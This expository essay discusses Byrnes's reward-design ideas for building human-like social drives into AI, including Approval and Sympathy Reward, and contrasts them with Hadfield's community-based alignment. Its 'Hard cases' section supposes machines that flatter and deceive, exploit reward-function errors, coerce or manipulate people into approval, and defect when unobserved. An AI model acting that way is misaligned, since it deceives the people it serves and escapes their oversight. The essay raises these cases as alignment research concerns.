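Imprinting shows how a crude inborn signal could become attached to something learned. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. Goslings without a mother have fixed on boots and boxes.

In Byrnes's sketch, the steering part has a rough detector for mother-like objects. During those three hours, whenever the detector responds, it trains a predictor in the learning part to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently. The predictor's output runs along a fixed connection to the steering part, which can now reward the gosling for staying near that particular goose or boot. Byrnes offers this as a plausible design, not established biology. The design relies on a crude detector training a better one, and on the training stopping before later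 experience can undo it. He uses both ideas again for people.

### From a smile to approval

Suppose a designer builds a machine to learn as the Victorian girl does, and gives it a detector for smiling faces and 1 point for each smile detected. The detector will respond to a smiling portrait and to a smile meant for the girl's brother, but not to a letter from her grandmother saying how pleased she was to hear that the girl had stood up for the vicar.

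Ordinary learning solves this only for a while. The letter may seem valuable because it reminds the girl of past smiles, but no smile follows, so that value fades, as it does whenever an expected reward stops coming. *Reward Function Design*, a 2025 collection of Byrnes's ideas, explains the difficulty with a spider. An inborn detector can make the sight of a spider unpleasant. If only sight counted, a person would feel better when she closed her eyes, and would eventually learn not to worry about spiders she can't see. Byrnes concludes that the brain must generalise before it calculates the reward, so that merely believing a spider is near is punishing.

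The rule for the girl who stands for visitors shows what this requires. Let p be a learned predictor's estimate of the reward she gets from thinking about her grandmother's approval, and suppose p is 0.4. If p replaces the missing smile, the value of standing settles at 0.4 instead of 0. But the predictor learns too. If it keeps training at a learning rate of 0.2 while no smile is in view, ten letters will reduce p to about 0.04. If its training pauses whenever nobody is there, p stays at 0.4. The numbers are invented, but Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar, so that people learn what others feel when others are present and don't unlearn it when alone.

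The predictor also needs something better than smiles to look for. Byrnes doubts that inborn reactions to facial expressions do most of the work, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He starts instead from the learner's own feelings, which the steering part can label because it produces them. In the girl's case, his proposal works like this:

1. When she is pleased and notices how she feels, the steering part trains a predictor to find the pattern in her cortex that goes with pleasure. AI researchers do something similar when they train a simple classifier to find a concept inside a network.
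2. She learns in the ordinary way that smiles and warm words go with pleasure.
3. Her grandmother comes in. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which for a fraction of a second turns her attention to her grandmother and away from her own feelings.
4. The smile brings the idea of pleasure to mind, and the predictor responds to it. Since the reflex is active, the steering part can treat this as someone else's pleasure. The predictor learns only when the girl is attending to her own feelings, so this moment does not untrain it.
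5. The steering part turns her grandmother's pleasure into a reward for the girl.

The reflex can also come to respond to the thought of a person, so the letter works as well, though more weakly.

How much reward she gets depends on who the other person is. In a simplified form,

reward = A × F × P.

P is how pleased the other person seems, and it is negative if they seem displeased. F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. A is the girl's own arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. If her grandmother is pleased and P is 0.5, with A and F both at 1, the girl gets 0.5. She gets 0.1 from a cheerful delivery boy she hardly notices, with A at 0.2, and −0.5 from a rival who is as pleased as her grandmother. Byrnes thinks arousal's real role is more complicated, since very high arousal can itself be unpleasant.

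So far, this reflex rewards the girl for other people's happiness in general. Byrnes argues that it is most active when people speak to her or look her in the eye, because that is when they catch her attention most strongly. At those moments they are usually thinking about her, so much of the pleasure she detects is pleasure with her, and the reflex rewards her for their approval. Byrnes named this effect Approval Reward in 2025. He calls the same circuit's effect at other times Sympathy Reward.

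Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, want admiration and follow norms, and also whose norms they follow. Thirteen-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds because they care much more about what the 17-year-olds think. Since imagined approval is also a little rewarding, people picture how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day by his guess, and feel proud or ashamed. This would supply what was missing from Heyes's account of guilt. A girl who stays in her chair when nobody is watching can imagine her grandmother's face and immediately feel bad.

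Norm enforcement is harder to explain. One reader objected that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so Approval Reward could sustain enforcement but not start it. Byrnes answered that anger comes first. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each is in the other's way, and they may get angry without any norm. Onlookers learn that people get angry at what they dislike, so a boy can then impress an honest friend by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how being in someone's way turns a friend into an enemy.

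### Whether this is still a minimal kit

Byrnes's design needs detectors for people, a reflex that redirects attention, predictors trained on the learner's own feelings, a way to pause the predictors' training, and a variable that marks someone as friend or enemy. Of these, Heyes lists only the detectors, or something like them. None of the components is specific to norms, so the design is not the kind of mechanism that Sripada and Stich propose, but it is much richer than a stronger liking for smiles.

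Heyes might still call the human change small if humans merely have a stronger version of an old circuit, since that would be a change of degree. If the circuit is new in humans, genes added a complex mechanism for dealing with other people's feelings, which Heyes denies. Byrnes thinks rodents may have a similar circuit. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they are friendly toward it, though he notes that a simpler reaction to happy squeaks might explain the helping. Nobody has identified the cells involved, and Byrnes describes the specific circuits as much more speculative than the framework behind them.

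His evidence that people inherit a drive to be admired is not strong. He argues that children crave admiration very early, that the desire seems universal, and that it varies between people as hunger and sensitivity to pain do. He adds that he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. Heyes could explain all of this by conditioned reinforcement. Even Tom Hanks's admiration could be exciting because he has spent a lifetime seeing people make a fuss of film stars.

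In an online discussion, Byrnes said he had no strong opinion about how complex the drives behind human social instincts are. He leaned against a single simple explanation because eye contact and disgust each seem to have their own circuits. But he thought it quite possible that the two or three most important circuits would reproduce most of what matters, and that hundreds of others would add only details.

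The other participant in that discussion wanted an even smaller kit, and argued that a general drive to explore and to gain control over the future is enough to explain the desire for status. Byrnes replied that curiosity alone could settle on anything, and that a curious machine might spend forever on the colours of pebbles or an endless mathematical pattern. It would therefore also need an inborn tendency to pay attention to people and their speech. Here he agrees with Heyes about what attention biases are for.

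### Hard cases

A child with the kit usually grows up among adults who wish her well, can see through most of her lies and are much stronger than she is, but a machine with the kit might not have such people around it.

#### Flattery and deception

Approval Reward depends on how pleased people seem, so flattery and undetected lies bring as much reward as honest help. Byrnes expects a machine to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because it is learning to predict people's reactions. For the same reason, he doubts that a designer could let the machine discover honest ways of winning approval and then stop the learning before it discovers dishonest ones.

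Byrnes puts more hope in pride. A man who loves the taste of wine will probably admire people who know about wine, imagine their approval and become proud of his own expertise. Similarly, a machine that hated being confused and enjoyed understanding things might admire people who explain the world truthfully and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes thinks this describes his own scruples about honesty, and concedes that familiarity may be part of why the idea appeals to him. The step from understanding to honesty is weak, because a confidence trickster also hates being confused but is happy to mislead others.

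#### Cruel company

A machine raised among people who admire cruelty would get Approval Reward for being cruel. Byrnes accepts that Approval Reward can support nearly any norm, from honesty to ruthlessness. Sympathy Reward discourages cruelty, because a victim's distress is unpleasant. But people escape that discomfort by hating the victim, looking away or deciding that the victim doesn't matter, and Byrnes expects the discomfort itself to push them to do so.

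Byrnes suggests that a designer could keep F, the variable for friend and enemy, always positive. The machine would then never enjoy anyone's suffering. It could still be indifferent to people it has learned to ignore, because A can fall to nearly zero for them. He also worries that a machine without spite might fail to recognise spite in others, since it would understand their feelings through its own.

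A designer would also have to specify how broadly the detectors respond. If they respond too broadly, the machine may spend effort on the welfare of objects such as teddy bears, and if they respond too narrowly, it may give no weight to the welfare of some people. A machine that met people mainly through text would see few faces and hear few voices, so copying the infant's detectors could easily lead it to disregard people.

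#### Power over its raisers

A powerful machine could get approval by threatening people until they praised it, or by changing their minds so thoroughly that they adored it, whereas a toddler can do little to parents who frown. Sympathy Reward alone is not a safeguard, because the surest way to make everybody feel good might be to strap them down and drug them. Byrnes wants Approval Reward in the design partly because most people would be horrified by that treatment.

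*Reward Function Design* uses a thought experiment to explain why people can restrain themselves even when nobody is watching. An all-powerful being offers someone a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, pressing it destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens, and the reward is a bubble tea for the person's spouse. Nobody will ever find out. Most people would refuse by then, because thinking about the aliens feels terrible right away. A machine whose rewards depend only on what an observer can see has nothing to stop it, and because it is rewarded for each unnoticed violation, it learns that such violations are good.

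Byrnes has also raised an objection to his own view. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught, which suggests that his honesty depends on some chance of discovery, however small. A machine clever enough to rule out discovery might then stop being honest. But he notices that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and that he readily disagrees with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that pride in one's own conduct can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if the designer sets it up correctly.

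#### A different childhood

Byrnes warns that the drives that make a child kind may not do the same for a machine, because they have only ever operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. A machine might think far faster than the people raising it and interact with thousands of them at once. They would also know it was a machine. A worker paid to frown at it may be bored or in a hurry, so the frown may be less sincere than a grandmother's frown at a child.

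Driving shows how easily we can overlook what upbringing contributes to learning. Byrnes contrasted how little instruction people need to learn to drive with the billions of dollars spent on self-driving cars. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that learner drivers have been around cars since infancy, and that a century of redesign has fitted roads, signs and vehicles to human abilities. Societies have presumably adapted child-rearing to children in a similar way. A machine with the right drives might therefore still learn the wrong things from an upbringing suited to human children.

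### Aligning with a community

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University and one of Wynn's co-authors, would put less weight on getting the drives right. In the abstract of *Alignment is social*, a talk she gave at the machine-learning conference ICML, she argues that human societies achieve alignment because people adjust their behaviour to shared judgements about what is acceptable, not because everyone is given similar innate preferences. People reach these judgements through institutions, which for her include courts and parliaments as well as arguments around a campfire and complaints about who left the milk out.

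Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person paid per box walks around the vase. She can imagine her employer docking her wages and other people thinking her a fool, so the community's rules fill the gaps in her contract.

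Hadfield therefore wants machines to have normative competence, a general ability to enter a community and work out what it accepts. Storing a list of norms wouldn't be enough, because norms change, sometimes as quickly as attitudes to masks did during the Covid pandemic. She thinks machines should look especially at what people punish. She also proposes digital institutions that could quickly tell a machine whether an action is acceptable, and juries of ordinary citizens to judge the machine's behaviour.

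This approach handles some of the hard cases better than others. A machine that answers to a jury can't succeed by flattering one owner. It would also keep learning from people after its childhood, so an odd upbringing would do less damage. But a machine that fits in with a cruel community will still be cruel. Hadfield said that aligning machines with human institutions came first, and that people should decide how far machines should help to change those institutions.

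One listener worried that institutions might drift from human interests once they no longer needed people to run them. Hadfield replied that a machine can obey institutions without taking part in them as a voter, juror or judge. But she granted that corporations, which are also artificial agents with legal rights, have influenced politics in harmful ways, and that machines running businesses might eventually want representation. Her distinction is useful in principle, but it would be hard to maintain if machines did most of the work that institutions depend on.

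Hadfield's proposal also requires drives. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she and her co-authors call for AI systems with incentives to recognise norms, comply with them and help enforce them, but someone still has to choose those incentives. If the machine complies only to avoid sanctions, it has the same motive as Byrnes's liar who fears getting caught.

### Byrnes's doubts about his own plan

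In later notes on building human-like drives into AGI, Byrnes says he would not copy human instincts wholesale, because they also produce bloodlust and status-seeking. He would keep versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out most of the rest. His preferred plan is to build a machine that wants to understand the dangers of advanced AI and tell people the truth about them, even when it is unwelcome. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that his other ideas seem worse.

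One reason is that the idea is roundabout. A designer who knew nothing about humans, he says, would never try to make a machine honest by combining a reward for other people's feelings with a dislike of confusion and hoping that pride in honesty emerged. He can't tell whether the idea really is that convoluted or he just hasn't found a simple way to describe it yet. He also doubts that the mixture would stay stable as the machine gained new powers and learned to modify itself.

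Pausing the machine's learning preserves its concern for absent people but creates a dilemma. If its gut reactions keep adjusting to its rewards, the machine will find and exploit the errors in the reward function. If they stop adjusting, it will respond to new technologies and ideas with reactions formed before any of them existed. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and observes that human societies face the same choice.

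The designer would also have to specify how strong Sympathy Reward is. If it is strong enough, it overwhelms everything else and the machine pursues pleasant feelings regardless of the consequences, while a weak enough reward has no effect. Byrnes reasons that some range in between should make the machine kind without making it ruthless, but he doesn't know where that range lies.
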